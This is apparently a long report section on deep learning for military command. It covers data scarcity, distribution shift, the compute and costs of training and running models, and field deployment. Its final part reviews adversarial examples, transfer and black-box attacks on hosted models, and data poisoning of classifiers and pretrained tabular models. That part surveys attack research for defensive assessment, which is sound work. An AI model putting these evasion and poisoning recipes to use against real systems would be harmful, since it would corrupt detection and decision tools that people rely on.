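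History also records only the result of the plan a commander chose, not the results of the alternatives. Suppose that in ten campaigns, five commanders attacked head-on and four of them won, while the other five went around the flank and two won. A model fitted to these ten rows would predict that a head-on attack is more likely to win. But the first five may have attacked head-on because they outnumbered the enemy three to one, in which case the data are a poor guide for a weaker force. A workshop can test whether early oil changes help by giving them to a randomly chosen half of its trucks and comparing the two halves, but nobody can refight a campaign with a different plan.

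Boosted trees have the same problems. A Bayesian network can use experts' estimates instead of training examples, but a handful of campaigns is also too few to check those estimates.

### What more data cannot remove

In the learning curve formula, more examples shrink the first term but don't change γ, which can be large when the task is to predict people. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with rock, paper, scissors. Even with a record of a million past games, a player can correctly guess the next move of an opponent who picks at random only a third of the time. An enemy commander doesn't choose purely at random, but has good reason to avoid doing what the other side expects.

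Probasco and colleagues compare this with the weather, which forecasters can predict reliably only about a week ahead, despite known physical laws and a very long record of instrument measurements. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, go further and argue that the knock-on effects of command decisions are "near impossible to predict or reverse". They offer no measurements to support this claim, which is probably too strong for the near term. For example, a model with good data on fuel stocks could predict that an army that has run out of fuel will not advance tomorrow.

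The wording of a forecast can hide how few cases support it. Probasco and colleagues prefer a screen that shows how often unrest followed certain signs in the past to one that shows a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. The screen should also show the number of past cases. If unrest followed in nine of ten cases, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The uncertainty is greater still if those ten cases may not resemble the present one.

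### Substitutes for missing wars

Of the several ways to make up for missing examples, developers now most often use pretraining on general text, which lets a language model summarise a report or draft an order in the right format after seeing one or two samples, or none. For these tasks, the shortage of military examples matters much less than it did in 2018. It is less clear how much pretraining improves judgement about which plan will succeed. A thousand books on the Normandy landings still describe only one invasion, mostly from the point of view of people who knew how it ended. Because the training text includes the outcomes of past battles, a model that recommends the right plan for one of them may simply have stored the result. A fair test needs events from after the training data ends, and there are few of those.

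Simulation can supply any number of battles. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at the US Army's research laboratory trained a deep network to command a force in a military simulator called OpSim. The simulator ran 212,000 battles in 44 hours. All of them were versions of one brigade-sized operation, and the final trials used the same simulator, so the results show that the network had learned that operation as OpSim represents it. In early experiments, a flaw in the simulator also let an agent send armoured units across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. For a parallel version built on the game StarCraft II, the team had to estimate how much damage each unit could inflict and survive.

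*Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and representativeness. A simulator may produce unlimited clean data that covers only a small part of what could happen. The study rated tasks from 0 to 4 for lack of data. Chess scored 0 because a computer can play an unlimited number of games under the real rules. Managing the radar of an airborne warning aircraft scored 2 because crews record vast amounts of data and can test their sensors on ranges, but have limited ability to simulate enemy jamming. Only one officer rated each military task, so the scores are rough, but the reasons behind them are sound.

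Simulation is most convincing where physics determines the result and engineers can check it, as with the path of a missile. Probasco and colleagues cite a 2022 review which found that few tactical or operational models outside physics had ever been adequately validated. A deep learning model trained on such a simulator learns the beliefs of the simulator's designers about how soldiers behave under fire. If those beliefs are wrong, training on more simulated battles will only reinforce the errors.

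The table models are a strong argument on the other side, since many of them learned entirely from artificial data and still beat older methods on real tables. But they learned a general skill, how to find a pattern in a set of labelled rows, and they still need the real rows to find it. No artificial table can teach a model how a particular enemy general reacts to a threatened flank. Synthetic images have a clearer use, since a designer who knows what a new tank looks like can render it in snow or at dusk. Real pictures are still needed to test whether a detector trained on the renderings finds the real tank.

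The last substitute is to have experts produce examples. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top level of StarCraft II, first learned from hundreds of thousands of recorded games by skilled players. No army has a comparable archive, partly because armies often don't keep their operators' reasons, as Vasankari noted. They could build one. Fifty officers who each wrote a plan every working day would produce about 11,000 in a year. A model could learn from these plans what a competent staff officer would propose, which may be enough for routine planning. But nobody would have carried out the plans, so the model would learn the officers' shared mistakes along with their skill.

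### Distribution shift

A learning curve predicts the error on new cases of the same kind as the training data. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of vehicles in desert and 30 per cent in forest, and that nine tenths of its training and test images show desert and the rest show forest. Its average miss rate in testing will be 7.5 per cent. If the next war is fought in forest, the detector will miss 30 per cent of vehicles, and training it on another million desert images may not lower that rate.

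Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with models that find flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different. They give no accuracy figures for that case. *Beyond IID* measured the effect of a similar change on tables, where some tasks required predictions for a country or hospital absent from the training data. Only two of the table properties it examined were associated with a significantly worse ranking for the pretrained models: more than 100,000 rows, and unfamiliar groups of this kind. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* reported that the newest version of TabPFN had caught up with the best alternatives on unfamiliar groups in tables of up to 100,000 rows. Both papers compare methods with one another, so their results do not show how far any model's accuracy would fall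 when an army moves to a new theatre.

The meaning of an input can change even when the input looks the same. In the earlier example, a sighting of bridging equipment raised the chance of attack from 10 to 31 per cent, assuming the enemy moved such equipment forward only 20 per cent of the time when no attack was coming. If the enemy starts doing so 60 per cent of the time, as a bluff, the same sighting should raise the chance only to 13 per cent. An analyst who suspects the bluff can change one number in a Bayesian network. A deep network or a boosted tree usually needs new examples, which don't exist until the bluffs have happened. Civilian models had the same problem in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits and, as Probasco and colleagues note, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail.

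Walsh and colleagues score tasks from 0 to 4 on how quickly such changes happen. Chess scores 0 because its rules stay the same, and managing an airborne radar scores 3 because the weather, the enemy's forces and the rules of engagement may all change often. Faster change limits how many current examples a model can learn from, and so how far its error can fall. If an army labels 500 images a day and each stays useful for 30 days, it never has more than 15,000 current examples. With a learning-curve exponent of −0.35, doubling the number of people who label images would reduce the error by about a fifth, but an enemy who repainted its vehicles every two weeks could cancel most of the gain.

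## The cost of training and running the models

An army pays to train a model once, before it enters service, to run it each time somebody uses it (inference), and to retrain it whenever the enemy, the terrain or the equipment has changed enough to make the old weights unreliable. An army that relabels images every few weeks, for example, also has to retrain its detector every few weeks. For a single model these three costs can differ by a factor of many millions, so a planner learns very little from the common remark that deep learning is expensive.

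### Counting operations

Engineers measure computing in operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave two approximations that are still in general use:

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

inference operations ≈ 2 × *N* for each token

Here *N* is the number of weights, or parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 2 comes from the weighted sums in each layer, which use each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires calculating how the error changes with each weight and with each layer's inputs. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward calculation, which brings the total to 6.

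The formula can be checked against *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its open language models. For a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, Meta's curves gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens as the best combination. The formula gives 4.0 × 10^25 operations for that combination, about 5 per cent above the budget.

Training a model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta's Nvidia H100 chips each sustained about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of their theoretical peak. At that rate, one chip would need 500 years and 16,384 chips would need 11 days, or 4.4 million chip-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for similar chips. At that price, the run would cost between $6.6 million and $13 million.

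Actual costs are higher, partly because hardware fails. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training for Llama 3, and describes an earlier Meta model that took 57 days to train instead of the expected 25 or so. Developers also pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about 10 per cent of research computing costs at OpenAI, 12 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 per cent at its rival MiniMax. At those proportions, an army training its own 70-billion-parameter model from scratch should expect to spend roughly $30 million to $140 million on computing, which is comparable to the price of a modern fighter aircraft.

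The formulas also assume a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which pass each token through only a fraction of their weights. For these, *N* should count only that fraction, although the computer still has to hold all the weights in memory. For small models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that leaving out the embedding table can bias the estimate.

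For a headquarters, the most important omission is the length of the input. Reading 200,000 tokens of reports, about 150,000 words, takes 2.8 × 10^16 operations by the formula, or 70 seconds on one chip. But a language model also compares each token with all the earlier ones. As *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, shows in its derivation, the cost of these comparisons for each token grows in proportion to the input length. The extra operations per token are about

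2 × layers × input length × width

where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this term because most of their inputs were 1,024 tokens long. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so at 200,000 tokens the term comes to 2.6 × 10^11, nearly double the 1.4 × 10^11 from the simple formula. The 70 seconds become about 200.

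That model could not process all the reports at once, because its limit is 128,000 tokens (*Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, 2026). Splitting them in half would cut the time to about 135 seconds, but the model would never process reports from different halves together.

### What a boosted tree costs

A boosted-tree model with 1,000 trees of depth 6 makes about 6,000 comparisons for each case, which a laptop finishes in well under a millisecond. Processing one token with the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 23 million times as many operations.

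The gap is real, but the two models do different work. The trees need someone to fill in each row of data first. An analyst reading 250 words a minute would need ten hours just to read the reports, and those ten hours would cost far more than 200 seconds of chip time.

Classical methods can also require a lot of computation. In a Bayesian network with 40 yes-or-no variables, a full table of the combinations has about a trillion entries, and exact calculation is practical only if the variables have few enough links that the full table isn't needed. There are 2.4 × 10^18 ways to assign 20 aircraft to 20 targets. Good algorithms skip nearly all of these assignments, though awkward constraints can still make the algorithms slow. Walsh and colleagues rate a command problem by the resources needed to solve an average case well enough, since the worst case may rarely arise.

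### Why planning costs more than recognition

A small image detector takes on the order of 10^10 operations to process a frame of 640 by 640 pixels. An hour of drone video, at 108,000 frames, takes about 10^15 operations, roughly one eightieth of the number needed to process the reports once. A hundred drones flying all day would require more computation than the reports, but each can carry its own small computer. A planning request, by contrast, is a single large job, and a staff waits for the result.

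Large models also need a lot of memory. Reddi (2026) notes in *MLSYSIM*, a framework for estimating such costs, that 70 billion weights at the usual 16 bits each fill about 140 gigabytes, while an H100 holds 80. The model must also store some intermediate results for every token it has read, which takes another 66 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens. The job therefore needs at least three H100s.

Models write much more slowly than they read, because the chips can process thousands of input tokens together but have to fetch all the weights and stored results from memory for each token they write. At the 3.35 terabytes a second per chip that Reddi uses, three chips need at least 20 milliseconds to write a token, about 60 times as long as to read one. A 1,000-token summary therefore takes at least 20 seconds, or about seven minutes if the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, as models now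 often do on hard problems. Extra chips help only up to a point, because each new token depends on the previous one. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) therefore counts one complete pass through the network, in sequence, for every token written.

The whole request uses about 0.4 chip-hours and costs roughly a dollar. If a staff uses one agent to draft each of three courses of action and another to criticise each draft, it pays up to six times as much. If each of Maven's 100,000 users made ten single-agent requests a day, the requests would keep about 16,500 chips busy around the clock, and the chips alone would draw about 12 megawatts. An installation of that size would be large for a small country, but it would use only about 1 per cent of the power of the biggest data centres.

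Testing the plans in simulation may take longer than writing them. The US Army laboratory team that trained an agent in the OpSim simulator ran about 1.3 battles a second. At that rate, testing three plans against 1,000 enemy responses each would take 37 minutes. The same simulations would take just as long for plans made without deep learning.

### Training by playing

Learning a strategy from simulated battles takes many processors. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar as a league of 12 agents that played against one another and against past versions of themselves. Each agent used 32 of Google's AI processors for 44 days and played 16,000 matches at once. In total, the league used about 17,000 AI processor-days, plus some 50,000 ordinary processor cores to run the game. But the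 finished agent had 55 million weights and ran on one high-end consumer graphics card.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, trained for ten months. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the computing at 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. The total is about 6.7 × 10^22 operations, roughly one ninety-fifth of the number used to train the 70-billion-parameter language model. Reinforcement learning leaves chips idle much of the time, but even at 10 per cent of an H100's peak speed, the same number of operations would now cost between $280,000 and $560,000, not counting the machines that ran the game. A defence laboratory could easily afford that, but it would have more trouble finding an accurate simulator of war, whereas OpenAI Five could train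 on the game itself.

### Retraining

The publisher of Dota 2 kept changing the game's rules, and OpenAI kept changing its own software. Training a new agent after every change would have been too slow, so the team developed methods it called "surgery" to fit the old weights into an altered network and continue training. It did this more than twenty times, about once every two weeks. The team switched to a new version of the game only eight days before the match against the champions.

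To measure what surgery had saved, the team trained a new agent from scratch under the final rules. This took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the computation used to train the original agent, and the new agent won over 98 per cent of its games against the old one. Surgery had kept the original agent up to date with the changes but had probably left it weaker than retraining from scratch would have. Retraining after each of the twenty major changes would have extended the project from ten months to about forty.

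Conditions in a war can change faster than an agent can be trained. Walsh and colleagues give the example of an operation in which knowledge of the surroundings stays valid for at least two weeks but probably not for more than a month. An agent that needs two months of training would be out of date before it was ready. AlphaStar's developers had a milder version of this problem when the set of official maps changed a few weeks before their test. They did not retrain the agent, and tested it only on the four maps that remained in the set.

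Most military models are cheaper to update. Retraining an army's small detector on the 15,000 images that are still current, going through them 100 times, takes about 4.5 × 10^16 operations. That is two minutes of arithmetic for one chip, though the real time might be an hour because small networks don't use a chip's full capacity. Training on deliberately altered images, to defend against deception, takes several times as many operations, which is still a small amount. Adjusting the 70-billion-parameter model to 100 million tokens of new documents takes about 29 chip-hours and costs less than $100, but the job has to be spread over about 16 chips because training needs much more memory than inference. In both cases the army will spend far more on people to label the new examples and test the new version.

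### What the largest models cost

The leading companies' training runs are much larger. *Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported in November 2026 that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. As of July, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 80 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter example. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to estimate that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) forecast that the most expensive run would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.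 The full paper behind that forecast, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), estimates that energy accounts for only 2 to 6 per cent of development costs.

Running costs have grown along with training costs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026. Very few defence ministries could spend that much, but they can instead rent a company's model or download an open one whose developer has already paid for the training.

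### Where the computers can sit

A remote data centre can have all the chips, power and cooling a military staff needs, but the communications link to it is a weak point. Air Force Times reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon expects degraded communications and disrupted networks in future battles, and that Russian jamming had already forced Ukrainian units to adapt. *French Army wants to keep adversaries guessing on see-through battlefield* (Ruitenberg, 2026) quotes General Bruno Baratz, head of the French Army's Future Combat Command, as saying that the military is "lagging far behind" civilians in bandwidth.

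The load on a communications link depends on the type of data. At about four characters per token, 200,000 tokens of reports make a 0.8-megabyte file, which a slow radio link of 64 kilobits a second can carry in under two minutes. High-definition video from a drone needs roughly 80 times that capacity for as long as the drone is flying. It therefore makes sense to run the detector on or near the drone and send back only the detections, while questions about text can be sent to a distant model whenever the link is up.

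A headquarters can bring its own server. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts, and the complete machine draws about 10. A diesel generator would burn about 70 litres a day to power it, not counting cooling. Nearly all that power turns into heat, as much as five large room heaters give off. The staff have to remove this heat from a tent or vehicle, and it may show up on an enemy's thermal camera. A permanent headquarters can manage this easily. The staff of a brigade command post that moves several times a day to avoid artillery fire may decide to carry other equipment instead.

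A computer in a vehicle may have a few hundred watts of power at most, and one on a small drone only a few tens, which is plenty for a detector. The main constraint on a language model is usually memory bandwidth. A computer built for vehicles may move about 200 gigabytes a second, roughly a seventeenth of the rate of one H100 GPU.

### Smaller and compressed models

Developers can shrink a model by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantisation), removing weights that contribute little (pruning), or training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). The table shows how size and quantisation affect the time a model takes to answer on a vehicle computer with a memory speed of 200 gigabytes a second. The times are lower limits for a short question and a 1,000-token answer.

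| Parameters | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Time to write the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | 12 minutes |
| 70 billion | 8 | 70 GB | 6 minutes |
| 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | 3 minutes |
| 8 billion | 16 | 16 GB | 80 seconds |
| 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | 20 seconds |

Models compressed to 8 bits per weight usually lose very little accuracy on general benchmarks. They lose somewhat more at 4 bits and a great deal below 3. Compression tends to hurt performance most on rare cases and, for language models, on long inputs, so average accuracy can hide important failures. If one vehicle in a thousand is a bridge-laying tank and a compressed detector misses all of them, its overall accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. An army should therefore test the compressed model separately on the equipment it most needs to find.

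Smaller models predict text less accurately. Kaplan and colleagues found that halving the number of parameters raised the prediction error by about 5 per cent. Going from 70 billion parameters to 8 billion would raise it by about 18 per cent, if the trend they measured on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters holds for models this large. Nobody can calculate from this figure how many more bad plans the smaller model would produce.

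Specialised training can recover some of the performance that small models lose on narrow tasks. When Meta added a little extra mathematics data at the end of training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved by 24 per cent on a test of school mathematics and 6.4 per cent on a harder one, while the 405-billion-parameter version hardly changed. A small model trained on an army's own report formats could do well at filling in reports, but it would probably do less well at judging an unfamiliar enemy move, because there is no such data to add.

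In the French Army, Baratz's command is looking at "frugal artificial intelligence" that uses as little energy as possible. The army has also built its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff. It developed its command system, Arcadia, with Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus, and used it in exercises in Romania and France before taking it to a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026.

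### When cost decides

Some military uses of deep learning need more money, hardware or time than is available. Few armies can train a model that rivals the largest commercial ones, and none could retrain an agent like OpenAI Five from scratch every two weeks. A small drone cannot carry the hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model, and a crew with seconds to respond to an incoming missile cannot wait seven minutes for a model to finish a chain of reasoning.

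For much of the work at a higher headquarters, heavy computation only makes the answer arrive later. Walsh and colleagues use the example of an operation that takes 12 hours to plan and 24 to execute. Seven minutes of computing would take up about 1 per cent of that planning time, and even an hour of simulated battles would fit. Computational cost is therefore a weak argument for keeping deep learning in the low layers. The resources available to run a model depend mainly on the level of command, and the headquarters that do the most planning are also the most likely to have generators, good links and time.

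Renting a remotely hosted model avoids most of the expense but makes the staff dependent on the supplier and the communications link. An enemy has a strong reason to jam that link just before attacking, when the staff most needs an answer. A smaller model on a local server is a reasonable fallback if officers have practised with it and know which questions it handles badly.

A force that runs software on a local server still depends on a foreign supplier if the software needs that company's licence or updates. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* treats reliance on American technology as a question of the French forces' freedom of action. Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* that General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, asked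 whether France should "adopt Maven blindly". NATO's headquarters replied that nations are free to choose their own systems. Justel said other European armies had told him they took Maven because they had no choice, and would switch if Europe could build an alternative.

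## How a model is deceived, and whether deep learning is worse than the alternatives

More computing power alone does not stop an enemy from feeding a model misleading input. In 2018, Eckersley advised keeping machine learning out of most command roles, partly because adversaries can fool it so easily. Experiments on other kinds of model give a mixed picture of whether deep networks are more vulnerable, but people often single out deep networks because the best-known demonstrations used them.

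### Many small changes

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model errs, often by a change that a person would not notice. Finding one takes nearly the same calculation as training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss *L*. An attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how *L* changes with each input, and moves the inputs to increase it. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

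*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

Here *x* is the list of inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel, and ε is the largest change allowed to any input. The sign is +1 or −1, so every pixel gets brighter or darker by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. In one demonstration, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, changed a network's label for a photograph.

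Stronger attacks repeat a smaller step many times, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change within ε. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) used a free online processor to attack a picture of a Georgetown University building in this way. A common image model classified the original as a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence and the altered version as a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence, though the two look identical to the human eye.

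A linear model shows how such small changes can have a large effect. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker moves all *n* inputs by ε, each in the direction that its weight makes most harmful, the score moves by

ε × *m* × *n*

where *m* is the average size of a weight. Suppose that *m* is 0.01 and that each input, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 0.01. A grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 inputs, so the score moves by 6.55. If the model converts scores to probabilities in the usual logistic way, a score of 3 means a 95 per cent chance of a vehicle. The attack pushes it to −3.55, which means less than 3 per cent. In a table row with 20 entries, the same change moves the score by 0.002, and the probability stays at 95 per cent.

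Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the picture's score by about 0.026, or 1/256 as much as the attacker's changes. A detector can therefore work well on grainy images and still be fooled by an attacker who knows its weights.

The comparison between picture and table exaggerates the gap because it assumes the same weight size for both, whereas a model with few inputs usually gives each of them more weight. If the inputs were independent and the two models' scores varied equally in ordinary use, the table's weights would be about 57 times larger, and the attack would move its score by 0.11. The picture's score would still move 57 times as far. However, an attacker can often change a table entry by much more than one hundredth of its range, because a false report of 12 trucks instead of 40 doesn't look unusual.

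A linear model has no hidden layers, but it can still be deceived. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. On all ten digits, the same attack caused errors on 99.9 per cent of the images for a shallow linear model and 89.4 per cent for a deep network. The deep network was more confident in its mistakes, at 97.6 per cent on average against 79.3 for the shallow model. The change of 0.25 per pixel was visible, but people could still read the digits.

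Many small changes to the input can add up to fool a model with many inputs, but this does not fully explain how deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail because they, too, behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this. It found that an image and its adversarial version fall in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

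Another possible cause is the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports the view of Ilyas and colleagues that datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but are easy for an attacker to alter. For example, a faint texture that means nothing to an analyst might appear with tanks in the training photographs. Any method that learns from those photographs could pick up the same pattern.

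### Attacks on older methods

Researchers were attacking classical methods before adversarial examples became a well-known weakness of deep networks. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) tested whether malicious PDF files could be modified to evade several detectors. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. Removing content could break the file, so the attacker was only allowed to add keywords. A linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The attacker mostly added the keyword with the largest weight until it reached its limit, then moved to the next.

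A small neural network resisted attack better at first, because its score was so flat in places that the gradient gave the attacker no direction. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that moved the altered files towards the features of harmless ones. Many of the stalled attacks could then progress, so the network had seemed robust partly because the original attack was weak.

Boosted trees have no useful gradient, since their output jumps whenever an input crosses a threshold. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, used an optimisation program to find the smallest change to an input that would make such a model misclassify it. The models had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, and the boosted trees, random forest, neural network and curved-boundary support vector machine all had test errors of 0.20 or 0.25 per cent. On 100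 digits that every model had classified correctly, the two tree methods were the easiest to fool by all four measures of the size of a change.

The program found the true minimum for the trees but could only approximate it for the neural network and the support vector machine, so those two may look more robust than they are. But it also found the true minimum for another model, built from linear pieces, which was about as robust as the neural network. The trees' poor result is therefore probably real for this task, though it may not carry over to tabular data, where trees are normally used.

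More recent tests use tabular data directly. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked trees, ordinary deep networks and two pretrained tabular models of the kind that now leads benchmarks. They took the older models from *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024), a public benchmark of more than 200 deep models with seven defences. The attacks had to respect the rules of each dataset, such as fixed relations between columns. For some of the models, the table shows the percentage of cases in the class of interest, such as phishing links, that each recognised before and after the attack.

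| Model | Type | Credit | Phishing links | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | Deep network | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| TabNet | Deep network | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| Random forest | Trees | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | Pretrained deep network | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
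| TabICL | Pretrained deep network | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

The most robust model and the least robust one are both deep networks. Boosted trees and the pretrained models do about equally badly, although the trees faced a weaker attack. The full attack has a first stage that uses gradients and a second that searches by trial and error, and only the second works on trees. These results give an army no reason to prefer boosted trees for safety, but they do support testing the particular model it intends to use.

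Methods that do not learn from data can also be deceived. If a written rule ignores any aircraft slower than a set speed, an enemy who learns the rule will fly below that speed. An enemy can mislead the Bayesian network described earlier by sending bridging equipment forward as a bluff, which requires a good guess about what the other side is looking for but no mathematics.

### Attacks that carry over

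The attacks so far mostly assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its weights. An enemy rarely has that knowledge. A black-box attacker can't see the model's internals, but can train a substitute on similar data, find altered inputs that fool the substitute, and hope they also fool the real model. In the PDF experiment, attacks using a substitute trained on just 100 files worked nearly as well as attacks with full knowledge of the model.

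The substitute can be a different type of model from the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, made adversarial examples for five kinds of model that classify handwritten digits and tried them on the others. A support vector machine misclassified 91 per cent of the examples made for a simple linear model, and a decision tree misclassified 87 per cent. The decision tree was the most vulnerable overall, with error rates between 47 and 89 per cent depending on which model the examples were made for, and the deep network was the least vulnerable, with rates between 1 and 38 per cent. The comparison is uneven because the attack on the decision tree changed the images much less than the other attacks did, which made its examples weaker.

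Papernot and colleagues also attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how they worked. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a linear substitute on the answers, and used it to make misleading images. Amazon's model misclassified 96 per cent of them and Google's 89 per cent. A military model that can be queried only on a closed network would be harder to copy this way, but an enemy might still capture a drone, or train a substitute on similar pictures it had collected.

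Adversarial examples transfer between models less dependably on tabular data. In the credit data of Djilani and colleagues, examples made for a neural network called VIME cut XGBoost's score from 67.9 to 10.2 per cent, as low as a direct attack on XGBoost did. In the phishing data, the same approach cut the score only from 97.4 to 72.9 per cent. An attacker who could not test the examples on the target model would not know whether to expect a large or small drop.

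This weakens one proposed safeguard, using a classical method to check a deep model's output. If both models receive the same altered picture, both may make the same mistake. When Papernot and colleagues had all five of their models vote, examples made to fool the linear model still fooled the group 44 per cent of the time. A second model is a better check when it uses a different source, such as radar, because the enemy then has to falsify both sources.

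### Differences that remain

Deep learning still has some disadvantages, mainly because of the tasks it is used for. Armies use deep networks for images, sound and text, where a single input contains thousands or millions of numbers and an attacker can spread a change across so many of them that no one notices. A classical model given the same pixels would have the same weakness and would usually be less accurate. When a staff can reduce the problem to 20 well-chosen columns of data, it removes most of the room for hidden changes, whichever type of model it uses, and has a short list of facts that someone can verify.

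The features that a deep network learns are opaque, so an officer who doubts its assessment does not know which fact to send a patrol to check. Bayesian networks, single decision trees and written rules are easier to read, but not all classical methods are. A boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 6, for example, can have 64,000 end points, which is more than anyone will read. Readability also carries a risk, because an enemy who steals a readable rule can see exactly what to fake.

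The most important difference is probably that deep learning models are often shared. An army that fits boosted trees to its own repair records has a model that exists nowhere else, but for language and images most armies start from a model that others have built. If its weights are public, the enemy can download the same model and practise white-box attacks on it for months, and some of those attacks may still work after the army has adapted the model to its own data. Pretrained models for tabular data bring the same risk to logistics. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, an attacker with only a tenth of the target's labelled rows sometimes did almost as well as one with all of them.

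Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that an enemy who has already broken into the computer can usually do more by tampering with the AI software than by calculating gradients. Such an intruder could change the output of a boosted tree as easily as that of a deep network.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

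Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from so that it makes mistakes later. The attacker may change labels, add false examples or create misleading events for the other side to record. Lohn describes how someone could release a harmless program that resembles malware they plan to release later, so that antivirus software learns to classify both as safe. Similarly, a military could hold repeated exercises near a border until the other side's warning model learns to treat movements there as routine.

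Lohn notes that poisoning works on nearly every kind of model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) includes attacks on support vector machines through altered training data. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), a thesis by Strom, a US Marine Corps major, compared poisoning with adversarial examples on a simple linear classifier in 10,000 simulated trials. A single poisoned point cut accuracy to 77.5 per cent of its former level on average. But to make the classifier err on a chosen target, the attacker had to move the poisoned point about 165 times as far as it would have had to move the target itself. A point that far from the others would be easy to spot on Strom's two-dimensional plots, but much harder to spot in data with thousands of columns.

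Pretrained table models have a weakness of their own because they classify a new case by its similarity to the labelled rows. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) flipped the labels of the rows closest on average to all the others. Three such models lost between 2.8 and 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, and two of the three lost more than an ordinary neural network trained on the same corrupted rows. Corrupting labels near the boundary between classes hurt the ordinary network at least as much as the pretrained ones. The pretrained models read the labelled rows at every run, so a corrupted table affects the next prediction.

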